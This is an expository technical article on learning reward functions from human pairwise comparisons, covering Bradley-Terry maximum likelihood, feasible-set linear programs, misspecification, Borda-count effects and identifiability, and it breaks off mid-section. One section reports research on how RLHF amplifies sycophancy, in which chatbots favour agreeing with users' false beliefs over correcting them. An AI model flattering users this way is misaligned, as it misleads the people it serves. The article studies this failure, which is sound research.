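# Reward learning under wrong models of human preference: maximum likelihood compared with feasible sets and linear programming

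## Fitting a reward to human comparisons

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from evidence about their preferences. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing a system might do, with higher numbers for better behaviour. A second algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Engineers use reward learning when nobody can write a good reward function by hand, as with a robot that should drive considerately or a chatbot that should be helpful.

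The evidence mostly comes from demonstrators, people or policies whose own behaviour serves as the example, or from evaluators, people who compare two pieces of behaviour and say which is better. Comparisons are the usual source for chatbots, partly because people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

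Any algorithm that infers a reward from people's choices must assume something about how the two relate. The standard method, maximum likelihood, assumes an exact formula for how people choose and looks for the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. The alternative assumes no formula and keeps every reward that agrees with the choices, usually as the solutions to a system of linear inequalities. Real people do not choose by the formula, so it matters what each method returns when the formula is wrong.

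### One comparison, treated two ways

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected human preferences in a grid world where a delivery robot moves across road cells. The robot loses 1 point for each white cell it crosses and 2 for each brick cell, but the learning algorithm is not given these penalties. Suppose an evaluator watches two short clips and prefers clip A, in which the robot crosses three white cells, to clip B, in which it crosses one white cell and two brick ones.

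Let $w$ and $b$ be the unknown rewards of a white and a brick cell. Clip A has a total reward of $3w$ and clip B has $w+2b$, so A is ahead by $2w-2b$. Maximum likelihood uses an assumed formula for the probability that a person picks A given that gap. The probability rises with the gap, so this answer alone favours rewards that put white far above brick, and only other answers can limit the gap. The set approach converts the same answer into the inequality $2w-2b\ge 0$. It keeps every reward that ranks white at least as high as brick, whether the gap is 0.001 or 100, and discards the rest.

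Now suppose 100 people answer, with 88 picking A and 12 picking B. Under the usual formula, an 88% majority corresponds to a gap of about 2, so maximum likelihood returns $w-b\approx 1$, the true value in this example. The inequalities conflict, because the 88 answers require $2w-2b\ge 0$ and the 12 require $2w-2b\le 0$. Only $w=b$ satisfies both, unless the method allows some slack (an amount by which a reward may violate a constraint). Maximum likelihood instead uses the 12 dissenting answers to estimate the size of the gap, but its estimate depends on the formula's assumption that 12% dissent means a gap of 2 rather than 1 or 10.

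### The Bradley-Terry model and its likelihood

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions: the situations a system passes through and what it does in each. The reward function $r$ gives a number to each step, and the total for a trajectory $\tau$, its return, is

$$G_r(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later steps less weight. For a language model the trajectory is a prompt with a response, and most systems treat the whole response as a single step, so the sum has one term.

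A preference curve (statisticians say link function) turns a difference in return into the probability that an evaluator prefers the better option. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, write it as a function $\Phi$ that never decreases and satisfies $\Phi(x)+\Phi(-x)=1$, so that a tie gives even odds. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formulated again in 1952, picks one particular curve, the logistic function:

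$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(G_r(\tau_1)-G_r(\tau_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

| Gap in return | Picks the option that is ahead | Picks the other one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The units of the reward gap are arbitrary. A more consistent evaluator behaves exactly like a less consistent one whose rewards are all larger by the same factor, so misjudging overall consistency only rescales the learned reward.

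The Bradley-Terry formula can fit any single pair, because any split of votes short of unanimity corresponds to some gap in reward. It constrains preferences only when pairs overlap, because the odds must then multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in general, a set of preference probabilities comes from some Bradley-Terry reward exactly when each option can be assigned a positive number so that the odds for every pair evaluators compare equal the ratio of the two options' numbers.

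To fit the model, assume that the answers are independent and multiply their probabilities together. Taking logarithms gives a sum over the $N$ answers:

$$\ell(r)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(G_r(\tau_n^{\text{chosen}})-G_r(\tau_n^{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the reward that makes this sum largest. Where the same pairs come up repeatedly one can group the terms, as Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, do. Let $u_i$ be the reward of option $i$, $m_{ij}$ the number of times evaluators compared $i$ with $j$, and $Y_{ij}$ the number of times $i$ won:

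$$\ell(u)=\sum_{i<j}\Big[Y_{ij}\log\sigma(u_i-u_j)+(m_{ij}-Y_{ij})\log\big(1-\sigma(u_i-u_j)\big)\Big].$$

With a single pair, the likelihood is highest when $\sigma(u_i-u_j)$ equals the observed share of wins, which gives the gap of 2 above. With many overlapping pairs, the estimate is a compromise between their observed shares. For chatbots, the reward is a neural network that takes the prompt and response as input, and training adjusts its weights to increase the same sum.

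### The feasible set and the linear program

A trajectory's return is a weighted sum of step rewards, where the weights are the discounted counts of its visits to each state and action. The set approach can therefore turn each answer into one linear inequality in the unknown rewards. In the version of Kim and colleagues, the return of the rejected trajectory may exceed that of the chosen one by at most a slack $\epsilon$, and every step reward must lie between −1 and 1. (The robot's penalties of 1 and 2 fit after halving, which leaves all rankings unchanged.) The rewards that satisfy all these inequalities form the feasible reward set, a region with flat sides. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, and standard solvers handle such problems efficiently. Here it either checks that the region isn't empty or picks one reward from it. The choice of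 reward matters because, with $\epsilon\ge 0$, the region always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, which is degenerate because it gives every trajectory the same return.

### What holds when the model is right

Comparisons form a graph, with a dot for each option and a line between any two that evaluators compare. If people do follow the Bradley-Terry model, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true rewards when the lines connect all the dots and the number of comparisons along every line grows without limit. Han and colleagues state this classical result for a fixed number of options. The lines must connect all the dots because otherwise some rewards can't be compared. For example, if evaluators compare A only with B and C only with D, adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D doesn't change the probability of any answer, so we can't use the answers to determine whether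 A has a higher reward than C.

The estimated rewards converge up to an added constant, because the formula contains only differences between rewards. Raising every option's reward by the same amount doesn't change the formula's result, so statisticians usually fix the constant by making the rewards sum to zero.

Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that a finite sample may have no maximum likelihood estimate, even if the comparisons connect all the options. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that an estimate exists exactly when one can get from any option to any other by following wins. An option that has never lost breaks this condition, and the likelihood keeps rising as its reward goes to infinity. If the model is correct, this problem disappears with enough comparisons, because the logistic curve never reaches 100% and so every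 option sometimes loses.

Most responses in a chatbot's training data appear only once, so evaluators aren't repeatedly comparing a fixed list of options. The guarantee that still holds concerns preference probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues show that if some reward in the model class reproduces the true preference probabilities, then with unlimited data the fitted reward also reproduces them on the pairs that the sampling distribution covers. Instead of being simply connected or not, options are connected to the degree that the training comparisons constrain the reward differences that matter at test time.

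They also tested this on real data by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They evaluated all of the models on one of the four, UltraFeedback, with labels from another reward model. Training on the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which had low connectivity to the test pairs, gave 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. Training on SHP, which had the highest connectivity but smaller reward gaps, gave 78.4%, and training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2%. These results fit the theory but are suggestive at best, because there are only four datasets and a model trained and tested on the same kind of text has an obvious advantage.

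### Five departures from the model

**A different choice curve.** In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a person adds normally distributed noise to the value of each option and picks whichever comes out higher. With noise of standard deviation 1 on each option, the resulting curve resembles the logistic curve near a tie but differs greatly far from it. When the values differ by 5, it gives about 2 mistakes in 10,000 comparisons, while the logistic curve gives 67. The extreme case is the greedy evaluator, who always picks the option with the higher reward, even if the robot's route is better by only a hundredth of a point. Such answers badly violate the standard model, although Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe them as the ideal case. Greedy answers drive the fitted probabilities towards 0 and 1, and Butler and Whelan, in *The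 existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show that no finite estimate exists for such data.

**A constant rate of mistakes.** A tired evaluator presses the wrong key in one comparison out of twenty, however obvious the right answer. Under the logistic curve, most mistakes occur near ties, and the rate falls to 7 in 1,000 at a reward gap of 5. This evaluator makes 50 in 1,000 at any gap. If the evaluator prefers A to B by 19 to 1 and B to C by 19 to 1, the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds to get 361 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are still 19 to 1. This is technically another curve with a different shape, but it deserves separate treatment because it levels off below certainty, even on the easiest questions.

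**Judgement by a quantity other than summed reward.** Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best actions available. In their example, one car speeds towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. Summed reward favours the first car because it has not hit the wall yet, but regret favours the second. A check on the odds can miss this departure completely, because an evaluator who applies the logistic curve to regret still obeys the multiplication rule. The numbers that fit those answers reflect regret rather than returns.

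**Several evaluators with different rewards.** Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If, say, 80% of the users are well off and would rather read something else, while the other 20% need the information, the pooled answers look like those of one person who mildly dislikes the topic (a reward gap of 1.4), although no user has that preference. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

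**Cyclic preferences.** An evaluator may prefer a short answer to a thorough one, the thorough one to a witty one, and the witty one to the short one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A reward that gives each answer a single number cannot represent a cycle, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) acknowledges this limit for reward models in general. A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle when no member's own preferences do. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

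Kim and colleagues describe their linear program as free of any preference model. It does not need a curve relating returns to choice probabilities, and the true reward satisfies every inequality that a greedy evaluator supplies. But the program still assumes that all the answers reflect a single reward, summed over steps. Both methods therefore have trouble when evaluators judge by regret, have different rewards, or give cyclic preferences. Any evaluator who makes mistakes, whatever the curve, also supplies some inequalities that the true reward violates.

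### Ambiguous questions and small samples

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed preference model and how people actually answer. Even if the model is correct, the learned reward can be wrong because there were too few answers, or because the questions asked could not identify the right reward with any number of answers.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward partially identifiable when several rewards fit the data equally well even with unlimited data. Knox and colleagues give an example. A safe action earns 0, and a risky action wins or loses at even odds, with a loss earning −10. The risky action is better if a win earns 11, but the safe action is better if a win earns 9. A greedy evaluator who compares outcomes ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result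 above the loss in both cases, so no number of answers can show whether a win earns 11 or 9.

Mistakes would help here. An evaluator who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers the safe result to the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. Skalse and colleagues prove that with unlimited data such frequencies reveal the relative sizes of rewards as well as their order, but they stress that this depends heavily on the precise structure of the noise. If the evaluator also hit the wrong key once in a thousand comparisons, those slips would far outnumber the informative mistakes and obscure the difference between the two rewards.

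Another ambiguity remains even under logistic noise. If both clips in every comparison have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward of each step cancels out and doesn't change the predicted answers. This is harmless when all trajectories have the same length, since the best policy stays the same. But when the robot can end its trip early, the constant can change the best policy. For example, adding 2 to a reward of −1 per step makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the destination forever. Resolving this ambiguity requires a different kind of question, such as comparing clips of unequal length, because more comparisons of equal-length clips provide no information about the constant.

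Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction for demonstrators. Two rewards may share an optimal policy, so the reward can be ambiguous even to an observer who knows exactly how the demonstrator plans. A wrong model of how the demonstrator plans is a separate problem. They do not expect anyone to eliminate it, because that would require a full account of how preferences produce behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

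Sampling error is the chance error in an estimate made from limited data. More data reduces it, which helps distinguish it from misspecification, at least in a simulation where the truth is known. Pukdee and colleagues generated comparisons from a Bradley-Terry model, then altered the probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them but the best-fitting reward stayed the same. On the unaltered data, the fitted probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons and 2.8 points with 131,072. On the altered data, the same increase in comparisons reduced the error from 10.2 points to 6.6. The error was still falling slowly at the largest sample, so 6.6 points slightly overstates the error that more data could not remove. The fitted reward approached the same target equally closely on both datasets.

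## What maximum likelihood recovers when the preference model is wrong

When Pukdee and colleagues altered their simulated answers so that no reward could reproduce them, the fitted reward still approached a definite limit as the data grew. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that maximum likelihood estimates generally converge to a well-defined limit even when the model is false, though that limit may not equal the quantity the statistician wanted.

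### The best-fitting reward

The limit is the member of the assumed family that lies closest to the truth, where closeness means Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a question with two answers, suppose a share $p$ of evaluators prefer the first option and the model predicts $\hat p$. The divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=p\log\frac{p}{\hat p}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}.$$

The KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones is zero when the prediction is exact, and it penalizes overconfidence heavily. Predicting 99.9% when the truth is 95% gives a divergence about thirty times as large as predicting 54.9% when the truth is 50%, although both predictions are off by 4.9 percentage points.

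Let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that an evaluator prefers option $i$ to option $j$, and let $q_{ij}$ be the share of all questions that present this pair. The best-fitting reward minimizes the average divergence over the questions asked:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\sum_{i<j}q_{ij}\,D\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(u_i-u_j)\big).$$

Pukdee and colleagues prove the same result for prompts and responses. The expected Bradley-Terry loss is a constant plus a multiple of this average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

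The true probabilities don't change with $u$, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the expected log-likelihood. This is the grouped sum given earlier, with $q_{ij}p_{ij}$ and $q_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ in place of the counts of wins and losses. The derivative of one pair's term with respect to $u_i$ simplifies to $q_{ij}[p_{ij}-\sigma(u_i-u_j)]$. At the optimum these derivatives sum to zero for every option, which gives the score equations:

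$$\sum_{j\neq i}q_{ij}\big[p_{ij}-\sigma(u_i-u_j)\big]=0\qquad\text{for every }i.$$

In words, each option's predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate against the mix of opponents it faced.

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, one reward makes every bracket zero, and the weights $q_{ij}$ don't affect the fitted reward. If the model is wrong, no reward does this, so the fit offsets predictions that are too high on some pairs with predictions that are too low on others, and the weights determine how much each pair's error counts. The same people's answers can therefore produce different rewards depending on which pairs they were asked to compare. One way to check whether the model is wrong is to reweight the pairs, fit again, and see whether the reward changes by more than sampling error.

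The usual measures of uncertainty don't reveal the problem. White showed that standard significance tests are invalid when the model is wrong. Econometricians often use corrected standard errors instead, but *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors* (Guggisberg, 2018) finds little justification for them in models of choice. The correction is useful when the estimate converges to the right value, which usually doesn't happen in misspecified choice models.

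Maximum likelihood can recover a reward that isn't sensible even when the preference model is correct. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. The recovered reward is then $\log\big(p_+(y\mid x)/p_-(y\mid x)\big)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the winning and losing sources produce response $y$ to prompt $x$. If engineers take all the winners from a strong chatbot and all the losers from a weak one, a response that the strong chatbot writes four times as often as the weak one gets a reward of $\log 4\approx 1.4$, regardless of what people think of the response.

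### How the choice of questions can reverse a ranking

The tired evaluator from the earlier example picks the better of two answers 95% of the time, whatever the gap in reward. Suppose four answers to a prompt have rewards of 10 (excellent), 2 (fair), 1 (poor) and 0 (useless), and the evaluator compares only three pairs: excellent with useless, fair with poor, and poor with useless.

Maximum likelihood can always fit three comparisons exactly if they form no loop, and a 95% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 19\approx 2.94$. With the useless answer at 0, the excellent and poor answers both get 2.94, and the fair one gets 5.89. The learned reward puts the fair answer far above the excellent one because the fair answer is two steps above the useless answer and the excellent answer is only one. Collecting more labels for the same three comparisons will not correct this.

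### When only the curve is wrong

Under some conditions, a wrong preference curve does little harm. *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ruud, 1983) studies this for discrete choice models, and *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) studies it for regression in general. For comparisons, the result applies when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy and politeness. If the feature differences between compared options have an elliptical distribution, maximum likelihood recovers the weights up to a common factor for almost any shape of the true curve.

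Let $x$ be the difference in features between the two options in a question and $w^*$ the true weights, so that the true reward gap is $t=w^*\cdot x$. The evaluator prefers the first option with probability $F(t)$, where $F$ is the unknown curve. Write $y=1$ if the evaluator picks the first option and $y=-1$ otherwise. The fitted weights minimize the expected logistic loss

$$L(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(-y\,w\cdot x)\big],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{z}).$$

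The proof needs one condition on the questions. Among all questions with the same true gap $t$, the average feature difference must be proportional to $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid t]=b\,t\quad\text{for some fixed vector }b.$$

Any elliptical distribution centred at zero satisfies this. Such a distribution has a density that is constant along ellipses of the same shape, and the multivariate normal is the standard example. Centring at zero is easy because the order of the options is arbitrary.

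Jensen's inequality does the rest. For a convex function such as $\ell$, the average of the function is at least the function of the average. Hold $t$ and $y$ fixed and average over everything else about $x$. The answer depends on $x$ only through $t$, so once $t$ is fixed, $y$ carries no further information about $x$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(-y\,w\cdot x)\mid t,y\big]\;\ge\;\ell\big(-y\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot x\mid t]\big)=\ell\big(-y\,(w\cdot b)\,t\big).$$

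The right-hand side is the loss at $(w\cdot b)\,w^*$, a multiple of the true weights. Averaging over $t$ and $y$ gives $L(w)\ge L\big((w\cdot b)\,w^*\big)$. So for any candidate weights, some multiple of $w^*$ fits at least as well, and because $\ell$ is strictly convex, the best fit must be a multiple of $w^*$. The multiple is positive as long as evaluators tend to prefer the better option. With a greedy evaluator, the multiple goes to infinity, but the direction of the weights is still correct.

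Getting the reward's scale wrong doesn't change any rankings, but it changes the predicted probabilities and affects the next stage of training. A chatbot is usually trained to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, so a reward twice as large as it should be has the same effect as halving the penalty.

The condition on the questions is strong. Suppose accuracy matters ten times as much as politeness to the tired evaluator, and each question presents two responses that differ by one unit in a single feature. Whichever feature differs, the evaluator chooses the response with more of it 95% of the time. Maximum likelihood therefore gives both features a weight of 2.94. The learned reward is then higher for a response that is two units more polite and one unit less accurate, which the evaluator would consider much worse. If the feature differences had followed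 a normal distribution, maximum likelihood would have recovered the ratio of ten to one from the same evaluator's answers, because many questions would have traded accuracy against politeness. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) notes the same weakness in ordinary least squares, which may fail to recover the direction when the average feature difference is not linear in $t$.

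Limiting the size of the weights can also make their direction wrong. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with a single greedy evaluator and three options. In one version, the true weights are $(0.1, 1)$ and the options have features $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,0)$ and $c=(-0.01,0.01)$, so the evaluator ranks them $a$, $c$, $b$. Without a limit, the weights would grow without bound while ranking all three correctly. If the weight vector must have length 1, the best fit puts almost all the weight on the first feature, because the two comparisons involving $a$ have far larger feature differences, so fitting them reduces the loss more. The learned reward then ranks $b$ above $c$, even though the model class contains the right direction and the evaluator makes no mistakes.

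Estimating the curve from the data is one way to avoid relying on elliptical questions, though it brings assumptions of its own.

### Pooled evaluators and the Borda count

The argument by Jensen's inequality holds only if every answer depends on one weighted sum of features, which is not true when evaluators want different things. For this case, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair comes up equally often and each option can have any reward, the best-fitting reward ranks the options by Borda count, an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that evaluators prefer it to the other options.

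The proof takes a few lines from the score equations. With equal $q_{ij}$, they reduce to

$$\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}=\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(u_i-u_j).$$

Adding $\tfrac12=\sigma(0)$ to both sides, as if each option also tied with itself, turns the right-hand side into $f(u_i)$, where $f(t)=\sum_j\sigma(t-u_j)$ is the same increasing function for every option. An option with a higher total on the left must therefore have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity back to Zermelo. Zermelo and most later authors assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true, but the theorem holds without that assumption.

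It also applies when the curve is wrong. If a single evaluator's probability of preferring $i$ to $j$ rises with the reward gap, better options have higher Borda counts, so with equal sampling of pairs, maximum likelihood recovers the correct order and distorts only the spacing. In the earlier example, the fair answer could rank above the excellent one only because half of the possible pairs were never compared.

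With several evaluators, the Borda order can conflict with majority rule. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A majority of 60% prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. Everyone prefers B to C. If all three pairs come up equally often, the Borda counts are

- A: $(0.6+0.6)/2=0.6$
- B: $(0.4+1)/2=0.7$
- C: $(0.4+0)/2=0.2$

So B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. Solving the score equations with C's reward fixed at 0 gives A a reward of 1.24 and B a reward of 1.55. The fitted model predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, but 60% actually do.

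Now keep the people the same and change the questions. The remaining questions are split evenly between A against C and B against C.

| Share of questions comparing A with B | Reward of A | Reward of B | Predicted share preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.24 | 1.55 | 42% |
| 50% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.57 | 1.22 | 59% |

The ranking flips when exactly half of the questions compare A with B. When 90% do, the fit closely matches the 60% majority on that pair but has larger errors on the pairs involving C.

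For chatbots, it is more natural to treat both responses as independent draws from some source. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem in this form, averaging the Borda count over opponents from the same source. In the example, B then ranks above A exactly when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. B's lead comes from beating C unanimously, so it depends on how often C is drawn. A language model that produces many paraphrases of C is enough to put B above A, even if nobody's opinion of A or B changes.

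*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a chatbot trained until it fully optimizes the fitted reward always gives the response with the best average rank, even when another response beats every rival in a majority vote.

Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants from the reward. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a broadly acceptable compromise, and there is a decent case for choosing B in the example, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40%. The usual complaint is that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that it gives evaluators a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to rank C above B, the Borda counts would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and their favourite, A, would win.

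Neither the Borda count nor majority rule accounts for how strongly people feel. If greedy evaluators split 60 to 40 between two responses, the majority might prefer its choice by 1 point and the minority might prefer its own by 10, which puts the minority's choice ahead by 3.4 points on average. If the strengths are swapped, the majority's choice is ahead by 5.6. The evaluators give the same answers in both cases, so no method that uses only these comparisons can tell the cases apart. Numerical ratings could distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on ratings converges to the average.

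### A negative reward gap from positive odds

People who audit preference data often want to know whether it favours some kind of response, such as flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) ask when a fitted reward will favour responses that agree with a user's false belief over responses that correct it. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard procedure of fitting a reward to comparisons and training a chatbot on it.)

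The measure of bias in the data is the average log-odds that evaluators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, taken over every such pair. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the log-odds for a pair equal its reward gap, so the average equals the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. A count of wins can favor agreeing responses even when their mean reward is lower. Suppose every correcting response is worth 0, 90% of agreeing responses are worth 1, and the other 10% are worth −10. Agreeing responses would win about 66% of comparisons, but their mean reward is −0.1.

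When the model is wrong, the log-odds can be misleading too. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing responses, $a$ and $b$, and two correcting ones, $c$ and $d$, which the chatbot produces with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Evaluators' preferences form a cycle: they prefer $b$ to $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ to $c$ 94% of the time and $c$ to $b$ 64% of the time. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the best-fitting reward favours correction by 0.066.

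The reversal occurs because the score equations match win rates, where a 98% majority is only 48 points above an even split. Its log-odds are 3.89, enough to outweigh all the other pairs combined. Without that pair, the average log-odds would be negative. Correcting responses win 51.6% of the mixed comparisons, so the fitted reward is less perverse here than it first appears. Shapira and colleagues also show that the tilt in the log-odds does determine the sign when it is large enough relative to the model's average prediction error.

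Whether agreeing or correcting responses get the higher reward matters because later training amplifies the difference. When public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt, the agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common as the number of candidates grew, while on the rest it made sycophancy less common. The two sets of responses were produced with different instructions, so stylistic differences may account for part of the gap.

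### What a richer reward model can fix

No reward can fit preferences that contain cycles without error. A reward model can also err because it can't tell some responses apart. Most reward models turn a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute a score from it. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss exactly into an embedding loss, from distinctions that the embedding erases, and an agreement cost, from the remaining preferences that no single score can reproduce.

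In the paper's example, three responses form a cycle in which two thirds of evaluators prefer each response to the next. If the embedding distinguishes all three, the best fit gives them equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair, and the whole loss is agreement cost. If the embedding instead merges the first and third responses, the second loses to the first and beats the third by the same margin, so the merged preferences are even and the agreement cost is zero. The fit still predicts 50% for every pair and the total loss is the same, but it is no longer classified as agreement cost.

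Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer embedding can hurt as well as help. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, an intermediate embedding size often had the lowest total loss. A richer embedding that keeps all the old distinctions still allows every reward that was available before, so with unlimited data, the best unrestricted score computed from it fits at least as well. The harm they measured must therefore come from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the score.

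Under the Borda theorem, an option that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee, called unanimity or Pareto optimality, can fail when the reward is restricted to linear functions of fixed features.

The counterexample uses two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One group of evaluators values $x_1+x_2$, and the other values $-x_1$. The six responses form three pairs of near-duplicates around the points (2,1), (1,1) and (0,0). The groups disagree about every comparison between responses near different points. If the first group makes up about 81% of evaluators, the best-fitting reward is close to $x_1$ alone. In the third pair, one response is at (0,0) and its near-duplicate is at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer the duplicate, by 0.01 each, but the fitted reward scores it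 lower. Differences this small have almost no influence on the loss, so the large disagreements in the other comparisons determine the weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. These are worst cases, built by choosing the model class first and then placing responses so that unanimity fails. They don't show how often a trained reward model overrules a unanimous preference.

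### Reweighting the answers

The best-fitting reward depends on the sampling distribution, so reweighting the comparisons may improve it. Halpern and colleagues describe a method by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang for handling paraphrases. It weights each response by the share of the response space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. Ten paraphrases of C then share roughly the weight that a single C would have had. With a small penalty on large rewards, adding a near-copy barely changes the fit, provided that people's preferences vary smoothly across the space. Someone still has to choose the distance measure, which determines which responses count as near-copies.

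For unanimity, Hollender and Kraiczy study linear rewards in an idealized dataset where the feature differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Unanimity then holds whenever at least two evaluators have different directions of preference. Because of the symmetry, an evaluator's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to that evaluator's own weights. If the fitted weights contradicted a unanimous preference, rotating them towards the direction everyone prefers would reduce their angle to every evaluator's weights. This would lower every evaluator's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

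Dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss makes the lengths equal. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. Both conditions are necessary in general, since Hollender and Kraiczy find a case where maximum likelihood fails although the directions are uniform and the lengths are only slightly unequal. In that case, two groups of nearly equal size want almost opposite things.

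This kind of reweighting does not guarantee majority consistency, which requires the learned order to match the majority's whenever the majority preferences form a consistent order. Dong and colleagues write that it does, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it does not, even in their idealized dataset. Ge and colleagues had already found that comparing all pairs equally often isn't enough. In the A-B-C example, raising the share of A-against-B questions above half does put A first, but choosing those weights requires already knowing the majority's favourite.

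Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that majority consistency is worth having here. If two groups want different things, it would require the reward to switch entirely from the first group's preferences to the second's when the first group's share drops from 51% to 49%. Many people would prefer a reward that shifts gradually, as the ordinary fit does.

Those who do want majority rule can get it by changing the labels instead of the weights. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the answers to each question with the majority's answer before fitting. With unrestricted rewards and equal sampling, the fit then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. Relabelling requires several answers to the same question, which most preference datasets for chatbots don't have, and it makes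 a 51% majority indistinguishable from a 99% one. The relabelled data look like a greedy evaluator's, so the maximum-likelihood estimate may not be finite, and the size of the learned rewards then depends on the penalty engineers add to keep them bounded.

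## How much reward error a small modelling error can cause

No model of how people choose will ever be exact, so maximum likelihood is dependable only if a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Two papers on this question seem to conflict. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that under certain conditions the reward error shrinks with the model error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Both papers study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a demonstrator's actions, but much of the mathematics also applies to learning from comparisons.

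### A worst case with continuous actions

Suppose a demonstrator in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta^*)$, where the parameters $\theta^*$ define the true reward. The learner assumes a different formula, $\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$, and picks the estimate $\tilde\theta$ that makes the observed actions most probable.

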